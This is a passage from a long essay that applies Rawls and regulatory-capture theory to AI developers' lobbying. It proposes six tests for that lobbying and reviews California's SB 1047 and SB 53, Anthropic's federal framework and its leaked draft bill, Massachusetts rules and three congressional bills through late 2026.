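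The best view is that the developer owes its fair share of the work to each living person whom the race endangers, at home or abroad. A developer can meet a duty to billions of people because it can argue for everyone's safety in one campaign, just as a factory can meet its duty not to poison a city's air by installing one filter. The developer's duty to prevent lasting damage to later generations is better understood as a duty about them rather than to them, unless Rawls's idea of what one generation owes the next solves the non-identity problem. Its duties to rivals are narrower and do not depend on either of these duties.

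### When people say they do not want the rules

A rival that says it does not want the rules gives up at most its own claim to help in escaping the race. Whether it can also object to being forced to obey them depends on their purpose. Rawls follows the economist Knut Wicksell in holding that when a public benefit goes beyond what justice requires, the government should pay for it only if people agree, more or less unanimously, on how to share the cost. He argues that forcing some citizens to pay for benefits that only others want is no better than forcing them to pay for other people's private expenses. The rival could use this argument against a rule that merely helped AI companies make more money, but not against one that justice requires to protect the public.

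A government can't release a developer from the duty either. On Valentini's account, the state has its own duty to protect its members, and one party can't cancel a duty that another party owes. President Trump's rejection of regulation may change where a developer should campaign, but the nurse has not released the developer from its duty.

A majority of voters is different, because they are among those owed the duty and also have authority over the law. Part of the nurse's complaint was that she had no say in how much danger to accept. If the country holds an informed debate and votes for speed, she has had a say. She may still think the decision reckless, but she is then much like someone who wanted a lower speed limit and lost the vote.

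People also differ in how much the rules matter to them. *The Significance of a Duty's Direction* argues that when one person owes another a duty, how much its fulfilment matters to the second person carries special moral weight. On that view, if most people were not much bothered by the risk, the developer's duty to them would weigh less. Someone dying of a disease that faster AI progress might cure would even have a strong reason to want the race to speed up. But the developer's duty to a minority who care a great deal about being safe would weigh more.

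A national majority also cannot speak for the person in Dhaka or for anyone born in 2060. Rawls says that a democratic government cannot override the electorate's clear decision about how much to save for the future. But he also thinks the electorate can be mistaken and can do grave wrong to later generations by causing irreversible damage. He finds such a decision more open to question because the people it injures are absent. A citizen who believes in democracy may oppose it, even by civil disobedience if the injustice is serious enough. A developer that lost a vote could respond much more mildly, for example by obeying existing law, continuing to publish its evidence and asking voters to reconsider.

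Voters also have to know what they are accepting. Rawls holds that a promise does not bind someone if the other party deceitfully withheld relevant information from him, and the same should hold for consent to a risk. If a developer hid an alarming test result until after the vote, it could not claim that the voters had released it from its duty.

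## Whether lobbying by powerful companies can itself be just

A developer that hides nothing from voters may still have far more political influence than they do. A nurse in Ohio and the chief executive of OpenAI have the same right to write to a senator, but the senator is much more likely to act on the chief executive's letter. Rawls considered this kind of inequality unjust, which makes it awkward to use his theory to argue that rich companies should lobby.

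### Rawls on money and influence

Rawls distinguished a liberty from its worth, meaning how much use someone can make of it. He usually let the worth vary with wealth, so if a rich believer can afford a pilgrimage and a poor one cannot, Rawls did not think the state should make up the difference. But he insisted that the political liberties keep their "fair value", so that everyone has a fair chance to hold office and influence political decisions, whatever their wealth or class. In section 36 of *A Theory of Justice* he warned that people with more wealth can otherwise control public debate, gain more influence over legislation, and then use the law to secure their own position. His remedies included funding political parties with tax money and distributing property widely.

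In his later Tanner lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls explained why politics needs special treatment. The political process has limited space, so people with more money can combine to crowd out everyone else. One person's prayers don't prevent another's, but if a Senate committee has time to hear six witnesses on an AI bill and the developers supply five, only one place is left for everyone else.

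The problem remains even when companies have good intentions. Rawls wrote that the wealthy can control elections without any bribery, because "shared political convictions and aims suffice". Five AI executives who sincerely favoured the same safety law, and spent heavily to elect people who agreed with them, would fit his description. He also thought a society is unlikely to establish or keep just institutions unless the political liberties have roughly their fair value. A company that secures a just AI law through heavy political spending may therefore make later just laws harder to pass.

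Rawls wanted legislation to deal with this. He thought a ban on large corporate donations to candidates would not unduly burden companies, and he criticised two Supreme Court decisions that obstructed such laws. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) struck down limits on campaign spending, and *First National Bank v. Bellotti* (1978) struck down a Massachusetts law against corporate spending on referendums. The Massachusetts law had an exception for proposals that materially affected the company's business, so an AI company could have campaigned in a referendum on AI even under a restriction that Rawls defended.

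Fair value conflicts with the duty to build just institutions less directly than it seems to, because it is a standard for political systems. Rawls says in section 36 that it does not settle what individuals must do, and a company that sends a witness to a hearing breaks no principle he addressed to it. But the company's duty to further just arrangements covers the electoral system as well as AI. A developer that campaigned for a safety law while fighting limits on corporate donations would be working for one just arrangement and against another.

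### Whether companies belong in politics

*Rethinking the Ethics of Corporate Political Activities in a Post-Citizens United Era* (Néron 2015) starts from a presumption that companies may take part in politics. (*Citizens United* is the 2010 decision that let companies spend as freely as individuals on advertisements about candidates.) One argument for the presumption is that people may form associations and speak through them. This argument fits a trade union better than an AI company, whose shareholders mostly want a return and whose engineers joined to do a job. Another argument is that democracy needs many competing groups to check one another's power and to inform lawmakers. A handful of very rich companies may not check anyone's power, but they can inform lawmakers, because they know things about their models that no one else does.

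Some defenders go further and say that companies should pursue their interests in politics just as they do in the market, but Néron disagrees. Like others who extend Heath's approach to politics, he forbids lobbying that preserves market failures, and he thinks companies have an obligation to promote rules that correct them. As an example of wrongful lobbying, he cites the Global Climate Coalition, a group of mostly American companies that fought limits on greenhouse gases and tried to discredit climate scientists. He contrasts it with an olive oil producer who presses for better monitoring in an industry full of fraud. A developer that campaigns for a law against dangerous shortcuts resembles the olive oil producer.

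This standard concerns what a company lobbies for and takes little account of how much influence the company has. Néron sees this problem in the case of Apple and Google, which supported the campaign against Proposition 8, California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage. People who care about political equality might welcome the cause and still object to companies having so much influence over the result. They could likewise welcome an AI safety law but object to how much influence companies had over it.

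The economist Robert Reich, whom Néron discusses, concludes that companies should stay out of politics. This would work well if every company did it. But a developer that withdrew alone would be in much the same position as one that slowed down alone, because its rivals would keep lobbying and lawmakers would hear only from them. Reich's proposal makes more sense as a law limiting every company's political spending than as advice to one company.

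Alzola's *Corporate Dystopia* argues that the wrongness of corporate political activity has little to do with its social consequences. If so, a good cause cannot excuse it. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2022), however, suggests that people in a society that is only partly democratic and has serious injustices should perhaps welcome the efforts of the powerful to put things right. But every company thinks its cause is just, including those that want no rules at all.

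Whether a powerful company's lobbying is just depends on the kind of influence it uses. A donation buys attention that someone else might have had. Published evidence about what a model did in testing helps ordinary citizens as well as legislators, and Rawls thought all citizens should have the means to inform themselves about political issues. Developers could do much of what the duty to create just institutions requires by publishing evidence, testifying and arguing publicly, without donating to candidates.

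### How an industry can acquire its own regulation

Even honest testimony can produce a law that mainly serves the company. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire and shape regulation for their own benefit. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, summarises his theory as saying that small organised groups win favourable laws by lobbying legislators, especially those on the committees that oversee their industry. Each member of the public has little reason to resist. If a rule adds a dollar a year to the bills of 100 million people and gives the money to one company, the company will lobby for it, but almost none of its customers will lobby against it.

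A company can also profit from a rule that costs it money, if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a licence to sell AI models costs every developer $50 million a year. Alder, which has annual sales of $5 billion, would pay 1 per cent of its sales. Cedar, a start-up with sales of $100 million, would have to pay half of its sales and would close. If Alder could then raise its prices by 2 per cent without losing customers, it would take in another $100 million a year and end up $50 million better off, so it has good reason to lobby for the licence.

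The rule is not necessarily bad. If Cedar's models were as dangerous as Alder's and Cedar could not afford to make them safe, the public might be better off without them. But if Cedar's models were harmless, the law could spare Cedar by applying only to models above a certain level of capability, or by setting the fee in proportion to sales. A developer that opposed both changes would need to justify its opposition.

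Self-interest and public spirit often lead people to support the same rule. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were closed. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "Bootleggers and Baptists", and the R Street Institute notes that they need not be cynical. An AI company can have both motives, and its executives may not know which is stronger.

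We can decide whether a law is a case of regulatory capture without knowing the companies' motives. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a fine that stops the race in Alder and Birch's prisoner's dilemma isn't capture. It leaves both companies and the public better off, so it would be a good rule even if Alder had asked for it out of greed.

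### Whether the charge fits AI developers

Critics have made the charge mostly against Anthropic. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House AI and crypto czar, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In the Reason magazine article *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation*, Nicastro applied the theory of rivals' costs, arguing that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and other rich companies because they can afford requirements that keep newcomers out.

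Wei and colleagues found little support for this version of the charge. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, mostly Americans from universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and Congress. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those three were sceptical. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

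Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. They mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems lawmakers discuss) in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and companies' control of information in 9.

This early, small study recorded what experts believed, so it cannot show what companies achieved. One interviewee doubted that companies wanted to shut out competitors partly because AI developers had not yet commercialised their products, which is no longer true. The point about billion-dollar training runs holds up better. A $50 million licence would not determine who can compete with OpenAI at the frontier, but it might prevent a small company from selling a modest model.

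Later work gives more reason to fear weak rules. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 capture tactics and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about AI regulation. The most common justification, which appeared in 16 per cent of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. They did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their counts depend heavily on which articles they read. They found lobbying in 40 per cent of the articles that researchers had shared with one another, but in only 3 per cent of those they sampled from Reuters.

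*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology companies have been remarkably unlikely in recent decades to lobby for regulation that keeps competitors out. The claim is useful here because its writer opposes a central AI regulator. The paper gives more weight to the risk that other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, might press a regulator to protect them from AI.

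Amodei answered the critics in an August 2026 post. He described a "Silicon Valley shorthand" in which regulation means capture and capture means concentrated power, and called it overly simplified. Many people elsewhere, he wrote, see regulation as limiting corporate power and helping ordinary people, though he did not necessarily agree with them either. He is right that the shorthand is a poor guide. A company whose rivals mostly fight regulation is unlikely to be leading a plot to regulate them all. But this does not show that any particular clause Anthropic asks for is free of capture, and the conditions for capture are present. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to fast innovation, concentrated resources and the gap between what companies and regulators know. Lawmakers who realise how little they know about AI will ask the people who know most, many of whom work for the developers.

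### Companies that think the rules unjust

Sacks may be right that licensing is a mistake. According to Fortune (2026), he called Amodei's proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China, without the same constraints, pulled ahead. A developer could add that licensing gives officials too much power over what people may build. If its executives believe that licensing is unjust, they can cite Rawls's duty as their reason to lobby against it.

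The duty is to further arrangements that are just, so a company does not meet it by furthering arrangements it wrongly thinks are just. If justice requires licensing, a developer that defeats it has failed in the duty, though it may deserve little blame if it considered the evidence honestly. But Alder and Birch have only their own judgement to go on. If Alder thinks licensing just and Birch thinks it unjust, the same duty leads them to lobby on opposite sides, and their campaigns may cancel out. Rawls would not find this absurd, because he thought that honest people who follow much the same principles will still disagree, and that democracy needs a loyal opposition.

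Kant, as Waldron reads him, thought people need a common authority because of such disagreement. That suggests a more modest duty for developers, to support fair public decision-making and leave the content of the law to others. They would answer lawmakers' questions, disclose what they know and obey the result. Everyone could accept this duty whatever they thought of licensing, and it would fit well with the fair value of the political liberties.

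It asks too little, though. Rawls described lawmaking as imperfect procedural justice, meaning that even a fair procedure can produce an unjust law. The nurse in Ohio needs a law that protects her, and a fair hearing is only a means to it. Suppose Alder's researchers know that a proposed week of testing would miss the most dangerous faults. If Alder only answers the questions senators think to ask, the bill may pass with that inadequate test in it. And where money already distorts the process, a developer that says nothing about the bill's content leaves the decision to whoever spends the most.

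The two duties can work together. Every developer should support a fair process and disclose what it knows, whatever it thinks of licensing. A developer that also believes the race endangers people should say which binding rule it wants. If Birch shares that belief but opposes licensing, it should propose another binding rule, such as making developers pay for the damage their models do. If it thinks the danger is exaggerated, it should publish its reasons and the test results that support them.

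Each company should be harder to convince when a conclusion would benefit it financially, although having a motive to believe something doesn't make it false. Birch has a motive to find strict laws unjust in the deadlock, where racing is profitable, and Alder has a motive to find the $50 million licence just.

### Six tests for a developer's lobbying

A developer's lobbying has a good claim to meet the duty if it passes six tests:

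1. The rule binds the company that asks for it.
2. Someone else enforces the rule.
3. The company makes its request in public.
4. The rule leaves room for stricter rules later.
5. The company shares what it knows about the risks.
6. The company does not fund efforts that defeat the same aim.

A rule can apply to a company without changing what it does. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which would cost them nothing while their competitors paid to catch up. If those practices are good, the law may still be worth having. But a developer that thinks the AI race is dangerous should also ask for rules that would sometimes stop it from doing something profitable, such as releasing a model before testing is finished.

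Outside enforcement matters because, as Ferretti argues, companies lack the legitimacy to settle these questions for everyone, and because a company that judges its own compliance has made little more than a voluntary commitment. The enforcer must be able to disagree with the company. Wei and colleagues recommend building up technical expertise in government, so that officials rely less on what the industry tells them. One interviewee expected companies to compete to hire whoever writes the first AI rules. A developer could address this on its own by promising not to hire officials who supervised it until several years after they leave their posts.

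The requirement that companies lobby openly follows from Rawls's view that political parties should be independent of private demands that nobody has argued for openly in terms of the public good. Openness also makes inconsistency easier to catch, which matters because Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Some evidence, such as the details of a security flaw that attackers could use, has to stay confidential, but the wording of a bill does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the company shared its draft of a federal bill with a small number of congressional offices. The public saw the draft only after it leaked.

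A weak law can be worse than none if it blocks a strong one. A company in the deadlock could campaign for a token fine to head off an effective one. Preemption, the displacement of state laws by a national law on the same matter, makes this easier, and Birhane and colleagues note that the tobacco industry has used it. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's leaked draft bill could forestall stronger regulation, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would revise it. A national standard can still be reasonable, since fifty conflicting state laws would be hard to obey. The safest version sets a minimum that states may exceed and that a regulator can raise.

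A developer that shares information has to include the inconvenient parts. An interviewee in the study by Wei and colleagues described companies that select examples of their own responsible conduct to suggest that they need less regulation. A developer could also publicise only its most frightening test results to promote a law that would suit it. Either way, its private knowledge would give it the kind of advantage over other citizens that Rawls feared wealth would give. It should publish its near misses, the tests that found nothing, and any evidence that the rule it favours would not work.

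The test about funding is the easiest to fail by accident. Trade associations generally lobby against AI regulation, according to a congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed, and lawmakers may take an association's position for the view of the whole industry. A developer that joined for unrelated reasons, such as tax policy, should state publicly that it disagrees, and leave if the association makes defeating the law a priority. Executives' personal donations are harder to judge because the money is their own. Research that Néron cites found that at least 83 per cent of directors and executives at Fortune 500 companies had made political donations. A chief executive who testifies for a bill and personally funds its opponents has not broken the company's promise, but senators would be right to doubt that promise.

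A developer that lobbies against a rule can be open, share what it knows and avoid funding contradictory campaigns. But it cannot show that it would accept a binding rule or an outside enforcer until it names a rule it would support. Opposition alone may be permissible if the rule is unjust, but it does not help build the missing institution.

None of the six tests limits how much a company spends on lobbying. A developer could pass them all and still hire a hundred lobbyists when a group representing the people who bear the risk can afford only one. Rawls's objection would still apply to that campaign, even if the law it sought were good. The developer can reduce the problem by relying on published evidence instead of donations, and by supporting limits on corporate political spending that would apply to it too.

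## What developers have asked lawmakers for

### Two California bills

Most frontier developers declined an early chance to support binding AI safety rules in California. State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have forced AI companies to take some steps to guard against an AI-caused catastrophe, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account by the bill's supporters. OpenAI, Google and Meta all wrote to Wiener with objections, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, backed the bill. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years.

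Anthropic did not support the bill at first. Axios (2024) reported in July that the company was suggesting changes that might win its support. In August, after amendments that Anthropic had helped to shape, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). The legislature passed the bill and Newsom vetoed it.

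Amodei gave his own account of SB 1047 in December 2026, in a post on X that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 printed in full in translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He was replying to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who had written that people should now judge Anthropic by what it does. Amodei says Anthropic concluded in 2024 that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. All the large companies hated it, he says, and Anthropic, with 500 employees, was too small to count as one. He says he drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, tried to soften the industry's opposition and telephoned Newsom. He also says one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

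Anthropic's 2024 letters confirm that it asked for changes and then supported the bill. Amodei's account is the only source for the phone call, the threats and the strategy. He also blames AI safety advocates, who he thinks helped unite the opponents of regulation by pushing too strong a bill. The advocates could answer that Anthropic gave Newsom little reason to sign by writing only that the bill's benefits were "likely" to exceed its costs.

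After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on AI, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill to match its findings. SB 53 required the biggest developers to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protected whistleblowers. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September 2025 but said it would prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state ones. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, no other large AI company had backed the bill by then, and large business and technology groups opposed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's AI code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

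SB 53 became law in a weaker form. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) reported that lawmakers gave up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025), found that late amendments had also narrowed the group of employees who could claim protection. Amodei says that Anthropic had earlier drafted a stronger version, which fed into the bill, and that Wiener had to compromise so that another large AI company, which Amodei does not name, would at least stay neutral.

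SB 53 fits a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues had expected large companies to want laws of this kind. Still, a law that copies good practice stops companies from abandoning it when competition increases. Amodei adds that SB 53 let Anthropic press for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he believes the company played a key role in Illinois, whose law he considers the strongest in the country.

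Lobbying can also continue after a bill passes. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. A developer that praised the law and then pressed officials to interpret it loosely would be undermining its earlier support.

### Political money

Leading the Future, the best-known political group in the debate over AI regulation, favours a single national framework over separate state laws. Investors and executives started it in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its first backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up its own political groups that year to fight state AI rules it disliked.

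Anthropic funded some of the opposition, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei says the company spent much of 2025 and 2026 on the defensive, including by funding efforts to counter Leading the Future and resisting several attempts in Washington to block state laws. In his June 2026 essay, he also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's own legislative proposals.

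Brockman's donations matter because he and Altman signed OpenAI's November 2026 call for limits on how capable AI becomes. He gave his own money, not the company's, and he could consistently want limits that the labs agree on among themselves while opposing state laws. But a legislator who knew about both the donations and the call would have reason to ask which government-imposed limits Brockman would accept.

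In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending more than $20 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Meta's figure covers many subjects besides AI. Companies must list the issues they lobby on but not which side they took, so a reader can learn from the filings that a company lobbied on a bill, but not whether it wanted the bill to pass.

Rawls's worry about money in politics applies to all of this spending, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's spending would be easier to defend if the company also campaigned for limits on what every developer may spend.

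### The federal proposals of June 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic mainly asked for disclosure laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the dangers, because nobody knew what they would look like. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding regulation, and he compared the regulator he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

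The rules proposed in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Cedar, the start-up with sales of $100 million in the licence example, would be exempt unless it spent more than ten times its sales on AI research. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants rules that only rich companies can afford.

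A covered developer would have to test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. It would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it. The evaluator could publish its disagreements. Fines would rise with the company's worldwide revenue.

The framework is less definite about how to stop a dangerous model. Its options include banning further releases until the developer corrects a violation and, in extreme cases, restricting models already in use. Its listed safeguards against abuse include requiring the agency to go to court for any remedy. In an emergency the agency could act first, but its order would lapse if a court did not uphold it in time. The framework would allow a federal law to displace some state laws only if that law were at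 least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and compliance would not shield a company from lawsuits. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that the company took the same position on preemption with Congress that month.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). At the time, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft bill. On the radio, Trahan responded to Democrats and advocacy groups who thought the bill would fail to rein in AI companies (WBUR, 2026, *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation*). To its credit, OpenAI made its blueprint public, but people can compare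 it with Altman's requests in those meetings only if someone who was there gives an account of them.

Another dispute followed in July over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The chipmaker Nvidia organised a letter against the government's idea of banning or limiting them. Masnick (2026) writes that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people noticed their names were missing, and that Anthropic never signed. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick thinks the rules it wanted would remove everything that makes such models useful. The charge of raising rivals' costs is more plausible here than in a dispute about frontier models, because Anthropic has released no open-weight models and competes with companies that have. There is also a legitimate safety argument for restrictions, since nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

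### Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill with a section on frontier AI. According to the Chinese financial site 中财网, in *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million would need an independent review of their frontier models' catastrophic risks every 120 days, and the results would be public. The state could not use those results to stop a company's work. Fines would go up to $3 million.

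Anthropic supports the section, arguing that the industry should not assess its own safety. OpenAI prefers the Illinois approach of one audit a year, which mainly checks whether a company follows its own guidelines. Ryan (2026) reports OpenAI's objections in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sides with OpenAI. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have lobbied legislators over the final text.

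OpenAI warns that frequent reviews would delay models that help defend computer networks. That would be a serious loss if each release had to wait for a review, but the reviews follow a calendar and cannot halt development. OpenAI's wish for uniform rules is reasonable, but if the Illinois rule became the uniform one, each company's own guidelines would set its standard, and a developer with weak guidelines could pass its audit every year.

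Anthropic's support is better evidence of sincerity than most of its statements, because a review every 120 days is more frequent than the six-monthly report in its own June framework. But the section would require less change from Anthropic than from its rivals, since Anthropic has already committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access. The maximum fine, $3 million, is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and much less for the leaders. In the invented races, Alder and Birch ignored a fine that was smaller than their gain from going fast. Publicity might influence companies more than the fine, if customers and legislators read the reviews.

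The AI section of the bill could still fail. The House passed its own version of the bill, without the AI rules, by 148 votes to 2 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). A committee from both chambers has been negotiating since 30 July, and the bill lapses if they do not agree by 5 January 2027.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

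The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal judge before it could block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Hashim adds that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

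The draft would also have displaced state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted, but not those on child safety and civil rights. Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department but certified their own fitness, and a developer could have paid its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter.

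The draft's blocking power was narrow. Attacks by OpenAI's agents persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown, though he wrote in September that they had hurt no one and done minimal economic damage. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that the far worse attack he feared was imminent, and a danger six months away might not qualify.

Hashim thought the draft looked like it came from a company protecting itself from a hostile administration. He also thought parts of it, including its provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, were better than the FRONTIER Act, the bill that grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's draft.

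An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a longer response, which Mowshowitz quotes and disputes. Cimino said that the damage thresholds came from California law and might need revisiting, and that the power to halt a model should come with protection against abuse. He conceded that the wording on preemption was imprecise and promised to change it. He also said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that does not constrain regulation.

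Mowshowitz answered that officials should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it in court afterwards, because some mistakes with AI cannot be undone. The government had already done roughly this when it made Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model, though in an improvised way that he thinks did lasting damage. Anthropic's June framework had listed such emergency orders as an option. Cimino called the draft a translation of the framework, but the draft was narrower on blocking and broader on preemption, and both differences would have helped Anthropic.

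### Amodei's principles and his defence

In November, a month after the leak, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five elements for any federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people controlling the process), and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei still thought that stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable.

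The essay also corrected the draft's position on state law. It said a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), with states free to go further in most areas. Companies would stay liable for harm when they failed to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed the regulator. Mowshowitz, one of the draft's harshest critics, agreed on both points, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

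In his December reply to Bullock, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. Anthropic should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill, he wrote, and the preemption section was too broad. He had not read the draft himself. Some congressional offices had asked to see the framework in legal language, and he regarded the draft as a quick attempt to meet their request. If Anthropic had been seriously trying to pass a bill, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks talking to members of Congress, and probably published the text.

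The explanation is believable, but it doesn't help Anthropic as much as he seems to think. A congressional office that receives a draft from a leading developer cannot know that its chief executive hasn't read it, and may well treat it as what the company wants. His own admission about preemption also shows that the draft contradicts his claim that Anthropic has always asked for the same things in private as in public. Still, one broad clause is a small part of what the company has asked for since 2024.

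Amodei makes a better argument about courts. He writes that an agency that can block models at will never has to explain itself carefully and may end up approving too much, while an agency that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. A rule that sounds lenient can therefore be strict in practice. This is a good reason to make an agency defend its decisions in court, but it doesn't justify leaving a dangerous model running until the agency wins, since an agency that acted first and had to defend its order within a week would also have to give reasons.

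People outside the dispute over preemption had a more basic objection. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reported that the post drew nearly 1.9 million views and considerable anger. One user asked why the head of a private company was drafting American laws at all, a complaint Rawls would have recognised. Amodei would presumably answer that legislators asked for the text and are free to ignore it. That is true, but legislators make such requests of few citizens.

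### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared them and found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, and that none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Hashim found that its July version would displace California's, New York's and Illinois's laws much as Anthropic's draft would, but Trahan's revised version would not. The revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A rule that applied only to deployment would not cover a model that a company's own staff used to build its successor,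 which is one of the dangers Amodei stresses most.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This resembles the licensing that David Sacks compared to a driving-licence office and the approach Amodei described by comparison with aircraft.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time if the danger is as close as Amodei fears.

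Anthropic has not endorsed any of the three in Amodei's reply, but he promised to support or seek to amend state and federal bills roughly according to how well they match his principles. The SAFE AI Act should do well by that standard, since it includes both the embedded evaluators and the speed limits. He might want to change its liability section, because he thinks responsibility should depend on fault. If Anthropic works against the whole bill over that section, people will have good reason to doubt the principles.

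In November, OpenAI's leaders asked for limits on superintelligence, but they wanted the labs to agree on them, so their request does not amount to support for any of these bills. The heads of Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord, but it says only that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time, so each of them remains free to oppose all three bills.

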